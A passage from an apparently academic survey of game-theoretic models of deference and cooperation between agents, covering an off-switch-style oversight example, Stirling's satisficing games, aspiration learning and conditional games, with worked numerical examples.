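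Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how deference can fail if the person doesn't understand why the machine is asking. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect that the shelf will collapse. Taking the item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and the operator would approve. Asking has a cost of 100, and the robot can predict the answer, so it doesn't ask and the load falls. (Unlike the machine in the original game, this robot can't switch itself off.)

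If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator takes the question as a warning and stops the robot. Without this understanding, the operator may change their opinion of the shelf only after some accidents.

### When the goal is not shared

Expected utility theory represents this kind of deference well without changing its rule of choice. But in all these models the machine's goal is the person's utility, so the designer has already decided whose interests count.

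Suppose instead that the machine is bargaining for a buyer, U is the action's value to the buyer, and the person who can stop the machine is a seller with exactly opposite interests. The seller will allow the action only when it is worth −10 to the buyer. Waiting then yields 0.4 × −10 = −4, the same as 6 − 10e when e is 1. The machine therefore treats the seller as it would a judge who is always wrong, and acts without asking.

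The same is true of Row in the standards game. If neither standard is about to become obsolete, Column knows nothing about the payoffs that Row doesn't. Row would get 2 by waiting and copying Column, but 3 by committing to A first. Column's preference for B is not evidence that B is better for Row, so it gives Row no reason to defer.

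## Settling for good enough: satisficing games

In the off-switch game, as in bargaining, an agent gives way only if doing so has the highest expected utility. Stirling and several colleagues proposed a different rule, under which an agent accepts any option that is good enough. Several options may be good enough, which leaves the agent some room to consider what others would accept.

### Weighing benefits against costs

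The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s. Simon's decision maker sets an aspiration level, a result they would be content with, and stops searching once an option reaches it. A buyer might take the first flat below a certain price instead of viewing every flat in the city. Andrew (2005), in a review of Stirling's book *Satisficing Games and Decision Making*, notes that people usually take satisficing to mean optimisation that stops early to save effort.

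Stirling and Moon object that aspiration levels are hard to set. To know what it can reasonably hope for, an agent may first have to find the best option, which is what Simon wanted to avoid. With two agents, what satisfies one may also depend on what satisfies the other. In the standards game, Row might be content with 2 if Column badly wants B, but hold out for 3 if Column hardly cares.

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, instead compare the benefits of each option with its costs. An option's selectability is how far it serves the agent's goal, leaving costs aside. Its rejectability is how much money, energy, safety or other resources it uses up, leaving the goal aside. Each measure divides a total of 1 among the options, as probabilities do, although nothing here is random. An option is satisficing if

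selectability ≥ q × rejectability.

The number q, usually 1, is the index of caution, and a higher q rules out more options. At least one option always passes if q is 1 or less, because the selectabilities add up to 1 and would add up to less than q if every option failed.

*Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) gives the example of a buyer choosing between five cars. Performance and reliability determine a car's selectability, and price determines its rejectability.

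| Car | Selectability | Rejectability | Highest q at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.133 | 0.067 | 2 |
| B | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.133 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.75 |

With q at 1, cars A, C and D are good enough. The buyer can drop D because C has the same benefits and costs less. To choose between A and C, the buyer needs a reason outside the rule, such as a tight budget.

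Stirling and colleagues adapted the rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi's work on which hypotheses to keep when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a stomach ache is indigestion with probability 0.8, and food poisoning or an ulcer with probability 0.1 each. It is much more important to know about an ulcer, so the value of rejecting that hypothesis is only 0.06, compared with 0.31 for food poisoning and 0.63 for indigestion. With q at 1, we should keep indigestion and the ulcer but drop food poisoning, even though it is as likely as the ulcer.

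### Joint and individual standards

With several agents, a single interdependence function covers everyone's selectabilities and rejectabilities. It assigns a number to every way the agents could favour one combination of options and reject another. Five agents with five options each would need almost ten million numbers, so designers build the function from smaller conditional statements, such as how selectable B is for Row if Column favours B. They combine these using the rules of probability. Adding up the relevant entries then gives the selectability and rejectability of each combination of options, and of each agent's own options.

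The joint and individual figures can support different choices. Suppose each firm in the standards game has a cost of 1 for adopting its favourite standard and 4 for adopting the other. We can base joint selectability on the firms' total payoffs and joint rejectability on their total costs.

| | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both choose B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
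| Row chooses A, Column B | 0 | 0.1 |
| Row chooses B, Column A | 0 | 0.4 |

When q = 1, only the two matches are jointly satisficing. For Row alone, each standard has a selectability of 0.5, but A has a rejectability of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and B has 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. Only A is individually satisficing for Row and only B for Column, so the firms mismatch if each does what is good enough for itself.

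Stirling and Moon prove a "negotiation theorem", which states that any option that is individually satisficing for an agent is part of at least one jointly satisficing combination. If every combination in which Row chooses A failed the joint test, adding up their selectabilities and rejectabilities would show that A fails Row's individual test too. Stirling and Moon infer that every agent has a place in the negotiation. The theorem does not guarantee a combination that is good enough for everyone at once, and this example has none.

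To find a combination that is satisficing for the group and for every member, each agent lowers its own standard, q, in small steps. An agent can also set a limit below which it will not lower q. If the agents reach their limits without finding such a combination, the negotiation fails, though some of them may still make a deal without the others.

If the two firms lower q in steps of 0.05, each finds the other's favourite good enough once q reaches 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.65 is just under 0.5. Both matches are then acceptable to both firms, so they need a tie-breaker, such as a coin toss. Stirling and colleagues treat the reduction in q as a measure of how much compromise a deal requires. In one of their own examples, a reduction from 1 to 0.933 is enough.

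These figures depend on adding the firms' payoffs, which VNM theory does not permit. Archibald and colleagues accept this, saying that their utilities can be compared between agents and cannot be freely rescaled. If we multiply Column's payoffs by 10, joint selectability becomes 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B. Row then accepts B once its q falls to 0.85, while Column still insists on B, so the firms choose B.

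Archibald and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated robots that had to visit all 100 points of a network while staying in radio contact. Teams of five made about 200 visits in total, compared with 121 for a robot working alone, but each member travelled less than half as far. Robots in the middle often stopped exploring to relay messages between the others. Although Archibald and colleagues point out that they had not explicitly programmed this sacrifice, their rule against any move that broke contact meant that some robot had to stay behind. The negotiation theorem does not cover this case, because they wrote separate formulas for the group and for individual robots instead of deriving both from one interdependence function.

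### The dilemma game

Stirling and colleagues apply their theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma by describing the two agents' attitudes with two numbers. The dissociation index measures how strongly the pair rejects mutual cooperation. The vulnerability index measures how strongly it rejects mutual defection, and a high value means the agents will risk exploitation in the hope of cooperating. The indices add up to at most 1, and any remainder goes to the two outcomes in which only one agent defects.

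Suppose dissociation is 0.2 and vulnerability is 0.6. The joint rejectabilities are 0.2 for mutual cooperation, 0.6 for mutual defection and 0.1 for each outcome with a lone defector. Stirling and colleagues use a rule to derive selectability from rejectability. If the agents reject mutual defection, they select mutual cooperation, and if they reject anything else, they select mutual defection. Mutual cooperation therefore has a selectability of 0.6, mutual defection has 0.4 and the other two outcomes have 0.

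With q at 1, mutual cooperation passes the joint test, since 0.6 is more than 0.2, and mutual defection fails, since 0.4 is less than 0.6. For each agent alone, cooperating has a selectability of 0.6 and a rejectability of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it passes too. Defecting has 0.4 and 0.7, so it fails. Both agents cooperate, in a single round and without a contract. Lower vulnerability leads to other results:

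| Vulnerability (dissociation 0.2) | Jointly satisficing | Individually satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Both cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.45 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Cooperate |
| 0.3 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Defect |
| 0.1 | Both defect | Defect |

The standard answer, mutual defection, is the special case in which dissociation is 1 and vulnerability is 0. Stirling and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because their model takes the players' inclinations into account, while VNM theory gives the same answer regardless of them.

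But the calculation does not use the payoffs. If a lone defector got 500 instead of 5, the result would be the same unless the indices were changed too. A lone defection gives one agent its best possible payoff but has a selectability of 0, even though selectability is supposed to represent each agent's own interest. The model leaves out the temptation that makes the game a dilemma. It also uses one set of attitudes for the pair, so it cannot represent a trusting agent paired with a ruthless one.

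### Deference with conditions

Archibald and colleagues distinguish categorical altruists, who always give up their own interest for the other agent, from conditional altruists, who do so only if the other agent wants to take advantage of the offer. An agent with a fixed weight on the other's payoff is categorical in this sense, because its attitude is set before the game.

In the standards game, Row could follow the rule "select B if Column selects B, and otherwise select A". Row's selectability for B then equals Column's. Row's rejectabilities remain 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and q remains 1. If Column's selectability for B is 0.7, B is good enough for Row and A is not, so Row accepts B. If it is only 0.55, A is good enough and B is not, so Row keeps its own standard, A. Row thus defers to Column's interests only when Column's preference for B is strong enough to offset B's drawbacks for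 Row.

The rule works because Column forms its preference first. If Column had the same rule, each firm would be waiting to learn what the other wanted. Archibald and colleagues build the interdependence function from networks in which influence cannot run in a circle, so the designer has to decide where influence starts.

Conditions can also make an agent vindictive. Archibald and colleagues model a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer can make only a high or a low offer. The proposer has an intemperance index, which measures its greed, and the responder has an indignation index. After a high offer the responder wants only to accept. After a low one it wants to refuse, with a weight equal to its indignation. These are some of the results with q at 1:

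| Intemperance | Indignation | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Low | Accepts |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | High | Accepts |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Low | Refuses |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | High | Refuses |

The second and third results resemble what people do in experiments, although Archibald and colleagues do not claim to describe human behaviour. The last result is odd because the responder refuses an offer that it wholly prefers to accept. Its individual selectability averages over both offers, weighted by how much the proposer favours each, and ignores which one the proposer made. The responder is therefore punishing the proposer for a greedy attitude that the proposer did not act on. Archibald and colleagues call this indignation unreasonable, and no negotiated compromise in their model includes it.

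### Learning what to settle for

Some of Stirling's colleagues went back to Simon's aspiration levels and let agents learn them. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, adapted a rule that Karandikar and other economists had published in 1998. The agent needs to know only its own actions and the payoffs it receives. In each round:

1. If the last payoff was at least as high as the aspiration level, the agent repeats its action. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
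2. The new aspiration level is λ × the old level + (1 − λ) × the latest payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1.

A λ close to 1 makes aspirations change slowly. Suppose both agents in the dilemma game start with an aspiration of 4 and a λ of 0.99. At first, no outcome satisfies both, so they keep switching and average a payoff of about 2 per round. After roughly 70 rounds, their aspirations fall to 3, and mutual cooperation becomes good enough for both. They soon both cooperate by chance and then keep cooperating. Mutual defection would satisfy them only if their aspirations fell to 1, and they are very unlikely to go that long without both cooperating.

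Stimpson and Goodrich tested the rule in a larger dilemma. Each agent divides its units between a private goal and a group goal. A unit is worth more to its owner in the private goal, but everyone does better if all the units go to the group. The payoffs are scaled so that each agent gets 1 if everyone gives everything to the group and 0 if nobody gives anything.

When two satisficing learners met, they usually gave everything or nearly everything. Cooperation became harder to find with more agents or more units to divide, and in groups of ten the average payoff fell towards 0.5. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly learned to give nothing. Crandall and Goodrich (2008) report in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* that the Q-learning agents had a cooperation rate of 40 percent in pairs and 20 percent in groups of ten. Learners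 that modelled their opponents' behaviour did no better, because in this game their choices did not depend on what the opponents did.

A satisficing learner should learn to give nothing when the other agents never give anything. Its aspiration falls as it loses, and for a while giving nothing is the only action that is good enough. If the aspiration falls slowly, the learner will probably try that action before others become good enough too, and then stay with it. Stimpson and Goodrich prove that a λ close enough to 1 makes this as likely as we want. With 10 units to divide, their formula gives a probability of at least 59 percent if λ is 0.99 and more than 99.9 percent if it is 0.999, though learning takes about ten times as long with the higher value.

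A cleverer opponent can do more damage. Stimpson and Goodrich acknowledged that a coalition could manipulate their learner, and Crandall and Goodrich showed that a single opponent could do so by "pumping". The opponent exploits the learner until its aspiration drops and it settles on a safe action, then lets it earn more for a while. The learner's aspiration rises, so it starts experimenting again and becomes vulnerable. In one game, another learning algorithm learned to exploit the satisficing learner without observing its actions or payoffs, although the other algorithm failed when λ was 0.999.

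Crandall and Goodrich therefore designed SALT, a version that occasionally resets its aspiration to a level that has produced high payoffs before. If the new level is no higher than what the agent can guarantee itself with one fixed action, the agent plays that action until the next reset. They proved that SALT's long-run average payoff cannot be much below this guaranteed amount, whatever the other agents do. The guaranteed amount is 1 in the dilemma game. It is 0 in the standards game, where either standard could lead to a mismatch, so the proof does not rule out an average payoff of 0 there.

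The 2008 experiments also included a stag hunt, in which two players get 100 each if both cooperate and 50 each if both play safe, but a lone cooperator loses 125. The satisficing learners got 100 each, while three rival methods got 50. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) similarly reports that agents that do not know the payoffs reach the better outcome of a stag hunt if they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes.

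In a game like the standards game, where a match on one player's favourite gives that player 100 and the other 75, the satisficing learners always settled on one of the two matches. The player who got 75 was satisfied and had no reason to change. The learners can compromise by lowering their aspirations, but they can't learn to take turns, because the algorithm repeats any action that is good enough. Taking turns would have given each player 87.5 on average.

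### Where the numbers come from

Stirling and Moon acknowledge that no general procedure exists for constructing an interdependence function. They advise designers to define selectability and rejectability for the problem at hand, write down only the relationships that matter, and combine them. A designer may be able to do this for robots that need to explore while staying in contact. It is harder for two firms, or for programs with different owners, because they must agree on what counts as a cost, on common units and on whose preferences influence whose, and these questions make up much of what they need to negotiate.

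Making the figures add up to 1 also creates a problem, because whether an option passes can then depend on the other options. Stirling and Moon say that their test depends only on each option's own merits. But suppose a dealer offers the car buyer a sixth car that is as good as C and three times as expensive as B. The new car takes up half of the total rejectability, which halves the rejectability of every other car. Cars B and E now pass the test with q at 1, although nothing about them has changed. A negotiator could likewise add a terrible proposal to make a poor one seem good enough.

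The index of caution, q, is another number that someone must supply. Under Zeuthen's rule, the agents' utilities determine who concedes next. In satisficing negotiation, each agent chooses how far it will lower q, and the theory gives no rule for where to stop. If Row in the standards game stops at 0.8 and Column will go down to 0.75, Column will accept A while Row still rejects B, so Row gets its favourite. If both stop at 0.8, they get nothing.

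An agreeable agent is therefore easy to exploit if the other side can choose its own limit. The other side can also exaggerate its preferences. For example, if Row defers to strong preferences, Column gains by reporting a selectability of 0.7 for B when the true figure is 0.55. Neither problem is serious when one designer controls all the agents. Stirling and Moon recommend their approach for agents that share interests and are willing to defer to each other, and they accept that maximising one's own benefit may be the only reliable approach in extreme conflicts.

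A newer definition of satisficing has a similar weakness. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) defines an equilibrium in which each agent plays one of its k best actions, given what the others do. If k is 1 for both agents in the dilemma game, they both defect. If k is 2 for both, every outcome is an equilibrium, because each agent has only two actions. If k is 1 for Row and 2 for Column, Row defects and Column may cooperate, in which case Column gets nothing.

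### Maximisation at another level

Stirling and colleagues derive their satisficing rule by maximising, although they present satisficing as an alternative to maximisation. They value each set of options at the total selectability of its members minus q times their total rejectability. The satisficing set is the largest set with the highest value. Archibald and colleagues state that the function they took from Levi is a VNM utility function defined over sets of hypotheses instead of single ones. The agent therefore still maximises an expected utility when it decides which options to keep, but it doesn't have to choose the best of them.

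This freedom helps in practice because two agents that each keep several options are more likely to have one in common. But in the dilemma game, the theory also recommends cooperation to an agent that would get more by defecting. A maximiser would also cooperate if its payoffs included its attitude to cooperation. Stirling and Moon would call this a trick, but a vulnerability index of 0.6 is as much the designer's choice as a weight of 0.7 on the other agent's payoff.

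Nokleby and Stirling (2009), in *Attitude Adaptation in Satisficing Games*, also warn that satisficing players with conflicting attitudes can behave dysfunctionally and do badly. They propose letting a population of players adapt their attitudes to improve their payoffs, and show that this leads the players towards a Nash equilibrium in attitudes.

Individual rationality then applies again, this time to attitudes, since each player ends up with the attitude that gives it the highest payoff against the others' attitudes. If the two firms chose their limits on q this way, Row would refuse to go below 0.8 whenever it expected Column to give way at 0.75. Column would reason the same way about Row, and if both guessed wrong they would get nothing.

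## Preferences that depend on other agents' preferences: conditional games

In conditional game theory, as in satisficing games, one agent's preferences can depend on another's, but each agent has a single utility function instead of selectability and rejectability functions. Stirling presented the theory in the 2011 paper where he objected to categorical utilities, and then in a 2012 book, *Theory of Conditional Games*.

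*Team agency and conditional games* (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019) illustrates the problem that conditional games address with a company board that must decide on a risky takeover. If the chair sends out the risk analysis beforehand, members can each settle on a view and come ready to defend it. If the chair presents it only at the meeting, members watch each other while making up their minds, and the vote may be different. Standard game theory starts from complete preferences, so it leaves out how members form them, which is what differs between the two meetings.

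### Conjectures and concordance

A conjecture is a hypothesis about which outcome an agent most prefers. A conditional utility function gives how much one agent would value each outcome if a conjecture about another agent were true. This differs from *Game Networks* (2013), where agents have preferences about what others prefer. An agent that nobody influences has an ordinary categorical utility.

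Suppose that in the standards game, Row's preferences are categorical and Column's depend on Row's. If we divide Row's payoffs by their total of 5, Row has a utility of 0.6 for a match on A, 0.4 for a match on B and 0 for either mismatch. Column's own payoffs would give it 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, but it will go some way towards what Row wants:

| If Row most wants | Column's utility for a match on A | Column's utility for a match on B |
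|---|---|---|
| A match on A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A match on B | 0 | 1 |
| A mismatch | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If Row's preferences change, Column's change too without anyone rewriting them, which is an advantage over adding a fixed concern for Row to Column's utility. But someone still has to write the table, and its numbers don't show Column's reasons. Column may be deferring to Row's interests or to Row's judgement, or it may be copying larger firms. Hofmeyr and Ross accept all three explanations, and count even unthinking imitation as a choice if incentives could change it.

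Concordance is a group utility that ranks combinations of conjectures by how little conflict there would be if each agent most wanted the outcome conjectured for it. Concordance can be high even when agents want opposite things, as a goalkeeper and a striker must in a penalty shootout. High concordance therefore does not show that the outcome is good for the members.

### Five principles and a product

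Stirling derives the group's concordance from five principles:

- Conditioning: agents' preferences may depend on the preferences of others.
- Endogeny: the group's ordering must come from the influences among its members. This excludes, for example, a weighted sum of utilities imposed from outside.
- Consistency: if we can describe the same information either as Row influencing Column or as Column influencing Row, both descriptions must give the same concordance.
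- Monotonicity: if some members prefer one option to another and the rest are indifferent, the group must not prefer the other option.
- Acyclicity: influence cannot run in a circle, so at least one agent has categorical preferences.

Stirling also scales utilities so that none is negative and each agent's add up to 1. By the aggregation theorem, the concordance of "Row wants x and Column wants y" must then be Row's utility for x times Column's utility for y given that Row wants x. Probabilities combine in the same way, so the chance of both rain and a late train is the chance of rain times the chance of a late train if it rains.

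The proof follows the physicist Richard Cox, who derived the rules of probability in 1946. Let F be the unknown rule for combining two utilities. With three agents, let x be the first agent's utility, y the second's given the first, and z the third's given both. We can combine x with y and then add z, or combine y with z and then add x. The answer must be the same, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

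Cox showed that if F is differentiable, there is a function f for which f(F(x, y)) = f(x)f(y). Stirling chooses f(x) = x, which makes F(x, y) = xy.

Addition satisfies the same equation, because (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), and f is then the exponential function. The scaling excludes addition, because a group utility built from sums would not add up to 1. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the scaling, which Stirling says involves no loss of generality.

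Stirling and Tummolini, in *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, later defended the product differently. They call an agent subjugated if, whatever the agent wants most, the group ranks it below the alternatives. They compare this to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Gamblers can avoid Dutch books only by obeying the rules of probability, and Stirling and Tummolini conclude that a group must obey the same rules to avoid subjugating anyone. But if all the agents have categorical utilities, adding those utilities with positive weights doesn't subjugate anyone either, so avoiding subjugation doesn't require the product.

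### Three people buy a car

Stirling's main example is a car that three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, buy together. Ann chooses the model (convertible or sedan), Ben chooses the maker (domestic or foreign), and Cara chooses the colour (red or green). Ann cares about model and maker. Ben cares only about the maker, but his preference depends on what Ann wants. Cara cares only about the colour, but her preference depends on the model Ann wants and the maker Ben wants.

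| Car | Ann's utility | Ben's utility for domestic, if Ann most wants this car | Cara's utility for green, if Ann wants this model and Ben this maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These preferences take 20 numbers to write down: 4 for Ann, 8 for Ben and 8 for Cara. The table leaves out the numbers for foreign and red because they follow from the others. If everyone cared about every feature and about everything the people before them wanted, the total would be 8 + 64 + 512 = 584. Conditional games are therefore practical only when each agent responds to a few things about a few others.

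Each person controls only one feature, so the group's score for a car is the total concordance of all cases in which Ann wants that car's model, Ben its maker and Cara its colour. A green domestic convertible has two such cases, because Ann might most want either kind of convertible, so its score is (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.207.

| | Domestic, red | Domestic, green | Foreign, red | Foreign, green |
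|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 0.023 | 0.207 | 0.081 | 0.189 |
| Sedan | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.048 |

A person's own score for a choice is the sum of the cells that contain it. Ann's scores are 0.5 for each model. Ben's are 0.49 for domestic and 0.51 for foreign, and Cara's are 0.426 for red and 0.574 for green. Stirling would call the group's best car a consensus if it also gave each person their best choice. It doesn't, because it is domestic and Ben slightly prefers foreign.

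The buyers therefore negotiate. Each refuses any choice that scores below their security level, and the group refuses any car that scores below a third of the lowest security level. The published result is consistent with a security level of 0.5 for each person, which makes the group's minimum about 0.167. Three cars meet that minimum: the green domestic convertible, the green foreign convertible and the red foreign sedan. Ben insists on a foreign car and Cara on a green one, so they settle on the green foreign convertible, which scores 0.189, even though the green domestic convertible scores higher.

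However, Stirling defines the security level as the highest score a person can guarantee themselves whatever the others do. Taken literally, this definition gives each buyer a security level of only 0.048. Ann can guarantee that score by choosing a sedan, Ben by choosing a foreign car and Cara by choosing a green one. With security levels this low, no buyer rejects any option, and Stirling's tie-breaker, the highest group score, selects the green domestic convertible instead.

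Even with the published levels, the outcome depends on a tiny difference. Each person has two options whose scores add up to 1, so anyone with a level of 0.5 accepts only the higher-scoring one. If Ben accepted 0.49, the domestic car would win. Stirling lets buyers lower their levels step by step, as in a satisficing negotiation, but only when no car passes every test.

### Influence in the two games

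In the standards game, the preferences above give a group score of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if both firms choose A, 0.4 if both choose B, and 0.12 if Row chooses A and Column chooses B. The group's best outcome is for both to choose A. Column's own scores are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, so there is no consensus. If Column deferred more to Row, with a utility of 0.9 for A when Row wants A, its own score for A would rise to 0.54, and A would become a consensus.

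The method fails if neither firm's preferences influence the other's. If Column always has a utility of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the group scores are 0.24 for each match and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if Row chooses A and Column chooses B. The mismatch scores highest, even though it pays both firms nothing. Stirling calls these scores "social welfare", but here they reflect only how strongly each firm favours its own standard. Stirling accepts that aggregation adds no information about a group whose members do not influence each other, and in that case he treats the game as a conventional one.

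Hofmeyr and Ross apply the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent, the leader, has categorical preferences, while the other agent, the follower, has preferences that depend on the leader's. The leader has a utility of 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.3 for exploiting the follower and 0.1 for mutual defection. If the leader most wants mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the follower wants the same. If the leader instead wants one agent to exploit the other, the follower has a utility of 0.3 for mutual cooperation and 0.6 for exploitation.

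After this influence, the follower's utilities are 0.69 for mutual cooperation, 0.18 for exploiting the leader and 0.13 for mutual defection. Neither agent now gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also a consensus, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

But the leader preferred mutual cooperation to exploitation from the start, so it never faced a dilemma. Whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium depends entirely on the leader's preferences. If the leader prefers cooperation, the follower will cooperate however exploitative its own preferences are, because the model assumes that it adopts the leader's wish. If the leader instead has the dilemma game's payoffs, its scaled utilities are 0.33 for mutual cooperation, 0.56 for exploitation and 0.11 for mutual defection. It then defects whatever the follower does,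 and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Conditional preferences can spread a wish to cooperate from one agent to another, but only if one agent already has it. Hofmeyr and Ross acknowledge that the resulting preferences, written as an ordinary game, would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Hofmeyr and Ross also consider a game in which the same match is best for both agents. Matching on the worse option is still an equilibrium, but only the better match is a consensus. They expect players who consider both their own interests and the group's to choose the better match, and argue that conditional games therefore generalise team reasoning, in which players ask what "we" should do. That players look for a consensus is a further assumption about how they choose, since it does not follow from Nash equilibrium alone.

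### Agents who defer to each other

Acyclicity rules out cases in which two people each try to do what the other wants, which is one of the most familiar forms of consideration. Stirling assumes acyclicity to keep the calculations manageable and accepts that this makes the model less general.

Hofmeyr and Ross argue that the restriction matters less than it seems, because once we know the concordance, we can use Bayes' rule to work out influence in the opposite direction. In the standards game, the concordance is 0.12 for "Row wants A, Column wants B" and 0.4 for "both want B". If Column most wants B, Bayes' rule gives Row a utility of 0.4/(0.12 + 0.4) = 0.77 for B.

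But we assumed that Row takes no notice of Column. The 0.77 makes sense as evidence. Since Column tends to follow Row, learning that Column wants B is a reason to think that Row does too, but it doesn't mean that Column influences Row. The consistency principle nevertheless requires the 0.77 to be a real disposition in Row to defer to Column, whether or not Row has one.

Later work allows circles of influence. *Social influence diffusion and coordinated decision making on networks* (Stirling and Tummolini, 2017) covers networks with and without them. *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) describes the method, which treats influence as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. The agents keep adjusting their preferences in response to each other's until the preferences settle.

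Suppose Row's utility for A is 0.9 if Column wants A and 0.3 if Column wants B. Column is its mirror image, with a utility for A of 0.7 if Row wants A and 0.1 if Row wants B. If r and c are Row's and Column's utilities for A, they settle when

r = 0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) and c = 0.7r + 0.1(1 − r).

The solution is r = 0.5625 and c = 0.4375. Each firm's preferences have moved closer to the other's, but Row still prefers A and Column still prefers B, so they still have to bargain or toss a coin.

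Oddly, what the firms wanted before they met also has no effect on the preferences the method gives them in the end. Those depend only on how each firm responds to the other.

The preferences are certain to settle in this way only if influence is sufficiently mixed, meaning that some power of the matrix describing a full circuit of influence has only positive entries. Complete mutual deference, where each firm simply adopts the other's preferences, fails this condition. If the firms start with utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for A, they swap to 0.4 and 0.6, then swap back, forever. Markov chains can therefore represent partial mutual deference, but they don't help when the deference is complete.

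### The arbitrary zero

In *Satisficing*, a chapter of the book on conditional games, Stirling (2011) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that it is generally impossible to derive a group's ranking from its members' rankings. Concordance combines numbers, not just rankings, so it does not contradict Arrow's proof. But these numbers must contain more information than VNM utilities do.

Stirling justifies the scaling by pointing out that a positive affine transformation leaves VNM preferences unchanged. That is true, but many such transformations give non-negative utilities that add up to 1, and they can lead to different group rankings. If we add 5 to each of Row's payoffs in the standards game, they become 8 and 7 for the matches and 5 for each mismatch. Row would still make the same choices, even between lotteries. Dividing by the new total of 25 gives utilities of 0.32, 0.28, 0.2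 and 0.2, instead of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. With Column's conditional utilities exactly as before, the group scores change:

| | Row's payoffs: 3, 2, 0, 0 | Row's payoffs: 8, 7, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.48 | 0.336 |
| Row chooses A, Column B | 0.12 | 0.184 |
| Row chooses B, Column A | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both choose B | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The group's best outcome is now B instead of A, although neither firm's preferences have changed. Adding only 1 to Row's payoffs would have produced a tie.

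We could prevent this by giving every agent's worst outcome a utility of 0. But that is a substantive decision about how to compare agents, much like the proposal to score everyone from 0 to 1. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013) makes the more modest claim that utilities with the structure of probabilities are a special case of additive utility functions.

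Ross and colleagues scale utilities by dividing each payoff by the sum of the payoffs. In their main example, the payoffs are in dollars. Money has a natural zero, but we still have to decide which money to count. An agent choosing between $10 and $20 has scaled utilities of 0.33 and 0.67. If we also count $100 that the agent already has, they become 0.48 and 0.52, which makes it look almost indifferent.

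### Social norms

Most recent applications concern social norms, which people often follow only if they expect others to follow them too. *Strategic theory of norms for empirical applications in political science* proposes a general account of norms for use with evidence from field and laboratory experiments. Ross and colleagues use conditional games to describe how people in a community shape each other's preferences, and ordinary games to describe what people do once those preferences are fixed.

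In a simulated public goods game used to test the idea, four players could each contribute $50, $25 or nothing to a common fund, and the norm was $25. In one population, each player had a fixed sensitivity to the norm, and one player with too little sensitivity was enough to make everyone stop contributing. The other population played the same game, but at random points the players went through a round of mutual influence, in which a player who supposed that the others would comply became more sensitive to the norm.

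When influence tripled a player's sensitivity for the norm contribution and halved it for the other two amounts, the number of times players complied over 100 runs of 50 rounds rose from 126 to 4,653. When influence tripled sensitivity for the norm contribution but left the other two unchanged, compliance rose only from 105 to 147. Ross and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and its parameters as arbitrary, so the results show that influence can greatly increase compliance but don't measure how much it does so among real people.

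Influence can also push groups apart, since two pairs of people who each grow closer within the pair may end up further from the other pair. Ross and colleagues add that conditional games are not useful for games played move by move when the solution relies on fixed preferences. This excludes models such as Rubinstein's, so conditional games are better suited to what happens before a negotiation than to the exchange of offers.

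A change of preference can hide a loss. Ross and colleagues note that when people adapt their preferences, the weaker often adapt to the stronger. In the standards game, a sufficiently deferential Column comes to prefer A, so by its new preferences it gives up nothing when the firms choose A. Someone who saw only the final utilities would learn that both firms like A, but not that Column had given way.

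Agents can also respond to preferences that nobody holds. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, distinguish two ways this happens. In preference falsification, people publicly support a norm they privately dislike because they fear the consequences of opposing it. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why support for Eastern Europe's communist regimes collapsed so quickly in the late 1980s. In pluralistic ignorance, people are wrong about what others do, as when American students drink heavily because they overestimate how much other students drink.

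In a negotiation, an agent may deliberately misstate its preferences. If Row claims a utility of 0.7 for A instead of 0.6, Column's score for A rises from 0.48 to 0.56. Column then prefers A, and A becomes the consensus.

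## Choosing as a member of a group

In a conditional game, agents' preferences can influence each other, but each agent still asks what it should do, given what it now prefers. Two other proposals keep the payoffs the same but change the question each agent asks. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and does its part. A Kantian optimiser asks what it would want everyone to do, and does that. In the dilemma game, either question can lead two agents to cooperate in a single round without a contract.

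### The Hi-Lo game

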